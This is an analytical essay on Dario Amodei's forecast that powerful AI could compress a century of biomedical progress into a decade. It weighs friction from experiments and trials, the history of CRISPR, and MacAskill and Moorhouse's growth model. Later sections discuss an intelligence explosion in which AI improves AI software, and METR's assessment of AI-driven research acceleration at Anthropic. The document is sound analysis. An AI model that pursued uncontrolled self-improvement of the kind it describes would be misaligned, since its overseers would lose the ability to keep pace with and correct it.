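# The "compressed 21st century": can physical and institutional delays hold AI-driven science to a decade-long timescale?

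## What the compressed 21st century thesis claims

The "compressed 21st century" is Dario Amodei's prediction that once artificial intelligence surpasses the best human researchers, it will advance biology and medicine as far in 5 to 10 years as human scientists would otherwise have in 50 to 100. Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before becoming chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the prediction in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He also expects experiments, missing data and human institutions to keep slowing research throughout. Most of the dispute about the prediction concerns these delays, or "friction", which here means anything that holds progress back other than a lack of intelligence.

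Amodei's claim of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years could mean anything from a fivefold to a twentyfold speed-up. Fifty years in 5, or 100 in 10, is tenfold, which is his minimum guess for how much faster major discoveries would come. He is even open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical of a century's worth in one year. The firmer part of his claim is therefore that the progress would take at least several years.

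Progress is also hard to measure against what unaided humans would have done, since nobody will ever observe that. Amodei's substitutes are to extrapolate from the last century, or to imagine ten more inventions on the scale of CRISPR (a tool for editing genes) and fifty like CAR-T (a therapy that reprograms a patient's immune cells). From this he draws up a list of results to expect:

- prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease
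- cuts of perhaps 95% or more in cancer deaths and new cases
- prevention of Alzheimer's and of most genetic disease
- better treatment of most other ailments
- a human lifespan of about 150 years, double the present one

He adds that the list rests on no rigorous method and will almost certainly prove wrong in its details.

### Powerful AI and the start of the clock

Amodei counts the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can act in every way a person working remotely can, including browsing the web, writing, ordering materials and directing experiments. It works independently on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification where a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment. The computers used to train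 it can then run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate problems or together. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

AI systems already met the speed figure in 2024. Amodei notes in a footnote that they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. The quality of thinking and the independence in his definition are harder to achieve. Amodei says that people most often misunderstand him about independence, because they picture AI as a tool that analyses data biologists have collected. He means a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new instruments when the old ones are inadequate.

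Amodei sets aside the question of when such a system will exist. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. His prediction is therefore conditional, so a reader may doubt that powerful AI is near and still accept that medicine would change within a decade of its arrival. The prediction is also hard to check, because it is unclear when the decade would begin. Amodei gives no test for whether a system meets his definition, and its parts could well be met at different times. An AI might outthink prizewinners in mathematics for years before it could run a biology laboratory unaided.

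### Five limits on what intelligence can do

Amodei places his view between two others that he thinks are false. One is that superior intelligence will build on itself and solve almost every scientific and practical problem within days or even seconds, an event that adherents of this view call the Singularity. He objects that someone still has to build the hardware and wait for the experiments. He does expect powerful AI to help create still more powerful AI, which could lead to an "intelligence explosion", or rapid rise in AI ability. But he thinks this will matter less for the rest of science than people imagine, because other things will by then be limiting how fast science moves.

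Amodei finds the opposite view equally implausible. On that view, real-world data and social factors already limit the rate of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He disagrees because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make much faster progress, provided they could act as well as analyse. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising the view as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully holds it.

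To work out where the truth lies between the two, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good, so the marginal return to pilots falls. Amodei proposes looking at the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task gets done when more or better intelligence is applied to it and everything else stays fixed. Where these returns are low, something else has become the bottleneck, and he lists five candidates.

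**Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace. A biologist may wait days or weeks for a culture, months for an animal experiment, and years or decades to learn a treatment's long-term effects on people. Often one experiment cannot begin until the previous one has produced a result, which is known as serial dependence. A project such as developing a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

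**Need for data.** Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but can't choose between them, because accelerators produce so little relevant data. Amodei suggests that a superintelligent physicist might do no better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

**Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems cannot be predicted far ahead, however intelligent the predictor. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under one another's gravity. This motion is generally chaotic, which means that tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every month, each tenfold improvement in the precision of the measurements extends the forecast by only one month. Even enormous gains in computing power therefore extend the forecast only slightly.

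**Constraints from humans.** Many things cannot be done without breaking laws or harming people, and an AI that shares human aims would not want to do them. Human constraints also include legal requirements for clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators all work technically, but in Amodei's view regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced their effect on the world.

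**Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

For biology, he singles out the first three and considers them intertwined. The body's chemistry is so complicated that clean data on any one part are scarce, and getting better data means waiting for more experiments. Human constraints come in later, during clinical trials.

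Of the five limits, only physical law is permanent. The others may slow progress at first but matter less as AI systems find ways around them. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now need live animals to find out, or build an instrument to collect the missing data. Governments might improve the trial system, or new jurisdictions might offer trials with less bureaucracy. The fact that an experiment takes two years today is therefore a much better guide to the first years after powerful AI arrives than to the eighth. For Amodei's forecast to hold, the workarounds must come early enough to help within its timeframe, and he calls the speed and order of events the key question.

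### Less confidence outside the laboratory

The tenfold figure applies to biology and medicine and, by the same reasoning, to neuroscience and mental illness. Amodei claims less for other areas. He is less confident that AI can deal with poverty than that it can invent technologies, because economies are intrinsically complex and subject to many human constraints, including corruption. He doubts that AI could solve the problem of central economic planning. He describes economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technologies, but calls this a dream scenario that will not happen by default.

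He is even more guarded about government and peace. He sees no strong reason to believe that AI favours democracy, because it can help either side in a conflict and because better propaganda and surveillance are tools for autocrats. He writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". His order of confidence fits the five limits, since extra thinking achieves less when a goal depends more on other people's consent or on defeating an opponent who also has AI.

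### Discovering a cure, proving it and ending a disease

Even within medicine, the prediction combines several steps that happen at different times. Researchers first discover a molecule or method that ought to work against a disease. They test it in cells and animals, partly to learn whether it is safe enough to give to people. Human trials follow in three phases. In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen people to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in a larger group of patients. In phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment in enough people, often thousands, to make the result credible. A regulator then decides whether to approve it. An approved drug still has to spread from first use to general use, a process called diffusion, which requires doctors to prescribe it, someone to pay for it, and patients to agree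 to take it.

"AI will cure cancer" can accordingly mean that someone discovers a cure, that trials prove it in patients, or that the disease is gone.

The gap between discovery and proof can be long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei puts the typical passage through the US or European regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years. At that pace, a drug that entered the pipeline at the start of the compressed decade would come out in its second half. He wants regulators to prepare now to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests and dose-finding studies, and he thinks that drugs with larger effects will need smaller trials. But a better drug does not by itself shorten the process of proving that it works, as Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, points out in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. A trial that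 tests whether patients stay free of cancer for five years has to follow them for five years. As an extreme case, Amodei concedes in a footnote to the 2024 essay that scientists might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years and be unable to know it yet.

Amodei also distinguishes between developing a cure and eradicating the disease from the world. He argues that medicines, unlike nuclear power, generally do get used once they are developed. But he estimates that it would take a huge effort for maybe half of AI's health benefits to reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He says that whether infectious disease is fully eradicated will depend on poverty and inequality.

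His list of results mixes the three meanings. Prevention of Alzheimer's might mean only that an effective preventive exists. A 95% fall in cancer deaths is measured across whole populations, so it requires a cure to be found, tested and delivered to nearly everyone at risk before the window closes. This is a far stronger claim than that the discoveries will be made, and friction can slow every stage.

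### How the wording has changed since 2024

Amodei has restated the prediction several times as powerful AI has, in his judgement, drawn nearer. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, repeated his definition of powerful AI almost word for word and said that such systems could be one to two years away, or considerably further. The June essay was a little firmer, saying that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI with more computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". Neither essay said that the compressed decade had begun.

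Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, reported August posts on X in which Amodei called this failure to deliver the most accurate criticism of the AI industry, including his own company. He wrote that talk of AI curing cancer had become a cliché, that most people found it deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." According to Transformer, no drug labelled as discovered by AI had reached the market by then. This does not count against the prediction as worded in 2024, because Amodei still placed its starting condition a year or two ahead, but it does mean that the prediction had no finished cure to support it.

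The next month, Amodei (2026) left out the condition about powerful AI, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", counting from the present. In November, he said in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's initial public offering that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*, 2026). Medical experts quickly disputed the forecast.

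| Statement | When the clock starts | Dates that follow |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 essay | When powerful AI arrives | 2031–2036, if it arrives in 2026 |
| June 2026 essay | When powerful AI arrives, likely 2027–2028 | 2032–2038, applying the 2024 window |
| September 2026 essay | At the time of writing | 2031–2036 |
| November 2026 video | At the time of recording | Before the end of 2036 |

The dates have hardly moved, and a charitable reader could take the September sentence as shorthand from someone who expects powerful AI very soon. But Amodei's promise has grown. In 2024 he expected that some rare and difficult cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. He listed heart disease under "improved treatment" and wrote that most mental illness could "probably" be cured. He also hoped that today's children would grow up to hear of disease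 as people now hear of smallpox. By November 2026 he had turned that hope into a forecast, with a deadline, that the diseases will be gone, which is the strongest of the three kinds of forecast.

The two versions also have different deadlines. If powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2035, the deadline for the 2024 prediction would be 2045, while the deadline for the one Amodei gave investors would still be 2036, however AI has progressed by then.

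## The case for about a decade

Amodei's forecast rests on a view of how biology advances. He thinks that a few discoveries do most of the work, and that they would come much faster if science had more brilliant people. The argument has five premises:

1. About one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology.
2. With many more talented, creative researchers, such discoveries would come at least ten times as often.
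3. Many of them, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so different teams can pursue them at the same time.
4. Most other progress in biology and medicine follows from them.
5. Every line of research still needs some rounds of experiments that nobody can skip or hurry.

Powerful AI would do the work of brilliant scientists. At ten major discoveries a year, it would make 50 to 100 in 5 to 10 years. Human scientists would take 50 to 100 years to make that many at the present rate of one a year.

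Amodei gives no count to support these numbers, and he qualifies the one discovery a year with "perhaps" and the share of progress with "arguably". But he gives reasons for the tenfold figure, some of which can be checked against history.

### Tools and what follows from them

Amodei's examples of major discoveries include CRISPR, advanced microscopes, cheap reading and writing of DNA, mRNA vaccines, CAR-T, and optogenetics, in which a flash of light makes a neuron fire. He also lists a few ideas, such as the germ theory of disease. Most of the tools work on many problems. For example, a biologist who can edit one gene with CRISPR can edit almost any other, so a single invention speeds up thousands of otherwise unrelated projects. Amodei quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who said science depends on "new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order."

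The rate of one a year depends on what counts as one discovery. Microscopy is a single entry on Amodei's list, though it covers several quite different instruments. Counting them separately would give a higher rate, with each discovery driving a smaller share of progress.

The size of the speedup depends on the premise that other progress follows from the tools. Suppose the tools account for half of progress, AI multiplies that half by ten, and the other half carries on as before. If the two halves simply add up, biology would move 5.5 times as fast as now, giving 55 years of progress in a decade, which only just meets the forecast. A full century would require the rest of biology to speed up too.

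DNA sequencing is a reason to doubt that it would. In *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024), a reply to Amodei published by Asimov Press, McCarty notes that the price of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. Yet McCarty thinks that biologists can now read DNA better than they can understand it, and that they often cannot tell which genes to edit to make a cell do what they want.

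McCarty also argues that tools like CRISPR themselves ultimately depend on a deeper understanding of how cells work, which biologists get from experiments. If so, an AI could not invent all the tools first and make the remaining discoveries in biology afterwards.

### Signs that talent is scarce

Amodei offers three observations that suggest more talent would produce more discoveries. If discoveries came mostly from luck or long trial and error, extra intelligence would help little.

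He says that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters. Feng Zhang, for example, helped to develop optogenetics as a doctoral student and later led one of the first two teams to edit human genes with CRISPR. But a first success also brings money, equipment and good collaborators, which make a second more likely, and a million new AI researchers would not automatically have them. Newcomers also did much of the work on CRISPR. In *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016), the geneticist Eric Lander credits about a dozen scientists and notes that many were near the start of their careers, several of them under 30. This is still consistent with skill mattering a lot, but it makes a small elite of repeat discoverers look less essential.

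Amodei also observes that discoveries often come years later than they could have. Sometimes nobody sees the idea, as he believes happened with CRISPR, and sometimes someone has the idea but the scientific community won't support it, as happened with mRNA vaccines. More intelligence helps directly with the first kind of delay, but it helps with the second only if the AI controls a budget or can persuade the people who do.

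Amodei's last observation is that successful projects are often "scrappy", or afterthoughts that few people took seriously, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. Francisco Mojica, the Spanish microbiologist who worked out what CRISPR does, turned to computer searches because he had hardly any start-up funds or laboratory space. But he was searching public databases that other laboratories had spent years filling. Small projects may also produce many of the discoveries simply because they are so common. Amodei does not count the failures, so his observation cannot show whether small projects are more likely to succeed than large ones.

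He also cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle. It did far better than decades of careful physics modelling, which is strong evidence that AI can find patterns people miss. But AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, so it could not have been built much before those structures were available.

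### What CRISPR waited for

CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a late discovery. He writes that scientists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. If they lacked only the insight, someone clever enough could have had the idea in 1987.

That year Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues in Japan were reading the DNA around a gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli* when they noticed a short sequence that recurred at regular intervals, separated by unrelated stretches now called spacers. Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre (2018), in *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence*, recall that the region took several months to read, compared with a day now. They think it was "hardly possible" to predict the repeated sequence's function then, because biologists had so few other sequences to compare it with, especially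 from viruses and other DNA that moves between cells.

In the early 1990s Mojica found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe from the Spanish coast. He reasoned that microbes so distantly related would share the pattern only if it did something important. Researchers wrongly guessed that it regulated genes, repaired DNA or helped divide the genome between daughter cells. Meanwhile, automated sequencers were adding whole genomes to the databases.

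Mojica had already compared the spacers with all known DNA and found nothing. In August 2003 he tried again with a larger database, and one spacer matched a virus that infects *E. coli*. The strain carrying that spacer was resistant to the virus. Within a week he had checked 4,500 spacers. Only 88 resembled anything known, but two-thirds of those matched viruses or other invading DNA. CRISPR was an immune system, in which a microbe stores pieces of invaders' DNA and uses them to recognize those invaders later.

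Most of the delay in those first 16 years came from a lack of data. A cleverer scientist might have guessed the answer sooner and sequenced the right viruses to check it, but the sequencing machines of the day would have limited the pace. A DNA-cutting system would also have looked less useful in 1987, because biologists didn't find until the mid-1990s that cutting both strands of DNA at a chosen place makes it far easier to edit a mammal's genes there.

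Journals then delayed Mojica's paper by about 18 months. Four rejected it, two of them without sending it to reviewers, and a fifth took a year to publish it. It appeared in February 2005.

Scientists at Danisco, a company that makes bacterial cultures for yogurt and cheese, confirmed the immune function by experiment in 2007. A year later Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer in Chicago showed that CRISPR attacks DNA, and predicted that it might be useful for gene editing. That realization therefore came 21 years after the discovery, not 25, as Amodei has it. Marraffini and Sontheimer applied for a patent but abandoned the application because they had too little experimental evidence.

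Nobody could have built the tool in 2008, because biologists had not yet found all its parts. One was a small RNA molecule that guides the cutting. Emmanuelle Charpentier had already become interested in the stretch of DNA that encodes it, but could not easily investigate further. She found the molecule after teaming up with Jörg Vogel, who was using a new generation of sequencing machines to list every RNA in a microbe, and they published the finding in 2011. In 2012 two teams steered the cutting protein to chosen DNA in a test tube, and in January 2013 Zhang's team and George Church's team reported editing DNA in human cells. Zhang had begun almost two years earlier and spent much of that time on practical problems, such as finding a version of the protein that did not clump in one part of the cell nucleus.

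When Lander wrote his account, he directed the Broad Institute, which was fighting over CRISPR patents. Vence reported in *"Heroes of CRISPR" Disputed* that the article did not disclose this conflict of interest. The conflict bears mainly on who deserves credit for the last steps, and Ishino and colleagues give much the same chronology for the earlier ones.

For about 16 of the 25 years, scientists mainly lacked data and tools. They spent about a year and a half waiting on journals. The remaining eight years went to experiments by a small number of groups. More talent would have helped most during those years, because CRISPR interested only specialists for more than 20 years, according to *On the Origin of CRISPR Cas* (2019). If AI had made everything after August 2003 go ten times faster but had not sped up DNA sequencing, CRISPR gene editing would have arrived in 2004, after 17 years instead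 of 25, or about 1.5 times as fast overall. This estimate assumes that scientists could have found the missing RNA another way.

Even if AI would have sped up sequencing as well, as Amodei could reply, sequencing is itself on his list of major discoveries. His best example of a missed opportunity is therefore also a case where one major discovery depended on another, which he believes is less common.

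Amodei's better reply is that AI would start with a large stock of data already collected. CRISPR in 2005 was an opportunity that few people were pursuing, and an AI able to read all of the biology literature could pursue every such opportunity at once. Amodei thinks there are hundreds. If he is right, that is more than enough for the 50 to 100 discoveries his forecast requires. If there are only a few dozen, progress would be very fast at first and then slow down as the AI waited for new data.

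### Discoveries made more than once

Much older evidence suggests that most discoveries wait for their prerequisites. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010, *Convergence*).

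If they were right, individual genius matters rather little. Even a genius can't make a discovery before its parts exist, and once they do, someone will soon put them together. CRISPR fits this pattern. Three groups published the link between spacers and invading DNA in 2005, within eight months of one another. Two teams got the system working in a test tube in 2012. The following January, two teams published back-to-back papers showing that it worked in human cells, and several others followed within weeks. An extra genius at any of these points would probably have saved only months.

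But the sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, attached two conditions to the idea. Discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. AI cannot supply the knowledge and tools merely by thinking, but millions of copies could pay attention to nearly every problem. Merton's theory therefore allows for a large speed-up on problems that nobody is studying even though the necessary knowledge and tools exist.

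Some repeated discoveries also come years apart. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, in discussing Merton's work, recounts that Henry Cavendish left many findings that others did not learn of until after his death, and that they made the same discoveries independently. This counts against the need for a particular genius, since the discoveries came anyway. It also supports Amodei's argument, because Cavendish had shown that the discoveries were possible earlier. Better researchers might have saved the years between the first discovery and the second.

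Ogburn and Thomas's list cannot show how common such gaps are, because it includes only discoveries that several people made. Nobody can list the discoveries that people could have made but didn't. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, says such lists are meant to show that several people tend to have an idea once it is "close" to existing knowledge. Amodei's forecast depends more on how many ideas are already that close, and how fast new tools bring others within reach, than on whether any one inventor was indispensable.

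### Why tenfold and not a hundredfold

Amodei argues against expecting a hundredfold speed-up because research has an unavoidable constant delay. Scientists have to repeat experiments and hardware designs some minimum number of times to learn things they cannot deduce. To make a century of progress in one year, they would need a great many things to work on the first attempt, including animal experiments and the designs of new microscopes and expensive laboratories.

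However, any number of projects can go through this delay at the same time. Suppose a typical discovery takes four rounds of experiments at nine months each, or three years in all. After one year, no project has finished, even if the AI is running ten thousand of them. After ten years, each team has completed three projects in a row, so the total is three times the number of teams.

Amodei can consistently be open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years and doubt a century in one. A thousand years of progress in ten years requires the same average speed as a century in one year, a hundred times the present rate. But a decade leaves time for several rounds of trial and error, and a year for hardly any.

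The thousand-year version relies much more on discoveries being independent. Human scientists working for a thousand years would build on dozens of generations of earlier results, while the teams in the example would get through only three. The teams might make a thousand discoveries, but nearly all would lie within a few steps of what biologists know today. Even a century of ordinary progress contains chains like the one from sequencing to CRISPR to CRISPR-based treatments. Three long steps of this kind might just fit into a decade.

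AI could also reduce the number of rounds. Amodei suggests it would design better experiments and learn more from the first round, so the second could focus on the key questions. *Riffing on Machines of Loving Grace*, a sympathetic reply on the forum LessWrong, likewise predicts that AIs will be superhuman at planning experiments. Better planning would shorten the delay, though someone would still have to run the remaining experiments.

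For the same reason, Amodei argues in a footnote that AI improving AI will matter less than people imagine. He says there that AI will keep getting smarter quickly, but he assumes that each gain in intelligence will do less for science than the one before. This contradicts a reader's objection in another LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, that he seems to picture a million AIs slightly cleverer than the cleverest humans for the whole 5 to 10 years, and gives no reason why progress should stop there. Whether Amodei's assumption holds depends on whether a vastly smarter AI would still need nearly as many rounds of experiments. He offers a general principle for thinking it would, but no evidence.

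### What would count against each claim

Historians could test the claims about tools and independence now. The argument depends most on the claim about talent, which is much harder to test before powerful AI exists.

| Claim | Status | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A few discoveries drive more than half of progress | Empirical, but Amodei gives no measurement | Histories of many important treatments trace most of the benefit to small, gradual improvements |
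| More talent would raise the rate at least tenfold | A guess with some historical support | AIs better than top biologists work for years with ample laboratory access, and major tools still appear about once a year |
| Most major discoveries are independent | Empirical, but Amodei gives no count | Most past discoveries turn out to have needed another recent one, as CRISPR needed sequencing |
| Other progress mostly follows | Partly empirical | New tools accumulate while effective treatments arrive at the old rate |
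| Research has a constant delay | Empirical for today's methods, a guess for future ones | AI predictions reliably replace most rounds of experiments, which would make the forecast too slow |
| AI improving AI adds little to other sciences | A guess | Each new generation of AI makes discoveries much faster than the last in the same laboratories |

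## The case for faster change

Some people who expect powerful AI think a decade is too cautious an estimate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress, and perhaps several centuries' worth, in less than ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast, which covers technology as a whole, on how fast AI is growing, whereas Amodei starts from how biologists make discoveries.

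### How fast AI research effort is growing

"AI research effort" here means the number of human researchers, working remotely, that it would take to do the same work. It rises because the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. In late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Less than three years later, a faster and better model cost about $0.04 per million.

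Together these trends would let companies multiply the number of AI researchers they run by 25 each year, even if none of them got smarter. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25 is an underestimate, because companies can also use the gains to build smarter models, and a few brilliant researchers often achieve more than many average ones.

Growth this fast could take AI from a negligible share of research to most of it within a few years. If AI did a thousandth as much research as humans do, it would match human output in just over two years. But this would require AI to be able to do every part of a researcher's thinking, because extra copies don't help with a task that none of them can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it fairly likely that AI will reach that point within a decade or two.

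They allow for the possibility that present trends will end. They estimate that the largest training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before running short of electricity or meeting other limits. In their conservative scenario, training has hit those limits by the time AI matches human researchers. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In their aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year.

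### Turning effort into years of progress

Ten million times the research effort would bring less than ten million times the progress. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "fishing out". Researchers working at the same time also duplicate one another's work, or "step on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard type of model from growth economics that includes both effects.

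A simplified calculation, which leaves out the duplication, shows how such a model works. Suppose technology advances steadily today only because research effort grows 4% a year. After a century, effort would be 50 times today's level, and the century's total would equal about 1,260 years of research at today's level. Fitting that total into one decade would require effort to grow about 850-fold during the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own model gives a factor of 600 or more.

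Even in their conservative scenario, effort grows far more than that, by a factor of ten million, which they convert into over 300 years of progress. In the simplified calculation, the first century's worth of progress would take just under five years, or about two and a half in the aggressive scenario.

Even large errors about AI may not change these results much. If the conservative scenario overstates research effort tenfold, correcting it lowers the simplified calculation's result only from 300 years to about 240. An error about what research needs besides thinking could matter much more.

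### Experiments and the average of all fields

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs equipment, manual work and experiments that nobody can speed up, such as human drug trials. They still expect a century of progress in a decade, partly because researchers with almost unlimited thinking time would use each experiment far better. It would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. AI could also reanalyse existing data, and simulations could often replace experiments in fields such as biochemistry and materials science.

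To allow for the remaining delays, they assume that research effort must grow ten times more than their model requires, or about 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Growth in the conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger than this. But they do not derive the tenfold allowance from anything, and it assumes that more thinking can make up for slow experiments. Even a millionfold increase in thinking will not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

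Their other reply is that overall progress is an average, so the slowest fields do not limit it. They write that enough progress in mathematics, computer science and similar fields could make up a century's worth even if there were none in medicine or particle physics. This argument depends on how much each field counts towards the average, and many people would not accept a revolution in mathematics as a substitute for a cure for cancer.

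It also means that their forecast could come true even if medicine made no progress. They name drug development as an area where progress would be "less explosive". They expect much faster technological progress overall than Amodei does, but they give little reason to think that his forecast for medicine is too slow.

### How an intelligence explosion would work

MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario includes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI software, such as the algorithms and the training data. Better software lets the same chips supply more research effort, which improves the software further. The cycle repeats without anyone having to build a new factory.

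The cycle won't necessarily speed up, because improvements also get harder to find. The first AI researchers might double the performance of the next generation, but that generation might improve its successor only 1.5-fold, and so on until progress fades. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of research input more than doubles AI capability.

The table shows why this threshold matters. The figures assume that the number of chips stays fixed, research effort rises in step with capability, and the first doubling of capability takes a year. Research input means all the research done so far.

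| Doublings of capability per doubling of research input | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| One | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Two | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If the pattern in the bottom row continued, the doubling times would shrink to zero after about three and a half years. Some physical limit would stop the process before then, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think the limit is far off. They note that, by some measures, training a language model takes very roughly 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses by adulthood.

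Past improvements in several kinds of software suggest that doubling research effort generally more than doubles performance. Even so, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at only about even. One reason for doubt is that AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and better software does not increase the supply of chips.

### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

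The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

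The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's staff also relied on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it, saying it could help competitors.

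METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by helping human researchers, since AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument works backwards from the result:

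1. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of two to three, which is four to nine.
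3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the speed-up may have to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, estimating on average that AI made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Cotra is alarmed because the gains could compound as better models make researchers faster still. On a simple extrapolation, superintelligence would then arrive within a year. But if the argument is right, making researchers ten times faster has only doubled the pace of progress, even in a field where experiments run on computers. Biologists who thought ten times faster would still have to wait for cells to grow.

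METR's estimate does not settle whether AI research has passed the threshold for an explosion, because a one-off boost from AI could also double the pace for a while. In an explosion the pace would keep rising, so a second measurement a year from now would be much more informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

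The estimate also covers only tasks with clear answers, but much of research is deciding what to try. Later in November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI with this weakness might run biology experiments very well but choose the wrong ones.

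Even a full intelligence explosion might not change Amodei's forecast much. It would bring powerful AI sooner, so the 5 to 10 years he predicts would start earlier. To shorten that period, the extra intelligence would have to speed up laboratories and trials, either by multiplying the physical work they can do or by reducing the number of experiments they need.

### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could multiply physical work almost as dramatically as it could multiply thinking. They expect this process to start later than the intelligence explosion and to move more slowly at first.

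The first stage would rely on human workers. They might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch what they do and advise them in real time, while other AI systems reorganized whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could roughly double the output of each worker and triple the output of each firm. The number of manual workers might also double as AI took over office work. Together these gains would raise total output about tenfold. This stage would need no new robots, so it could start quite soon after AI became good enough, if workers and regulators allowed it.

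In the next stage, robots would do all the physical work, including making more robots and the factories that build them. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar think the first doubling after full automation would take about one year, although elsewhere in the paper they say a few years.

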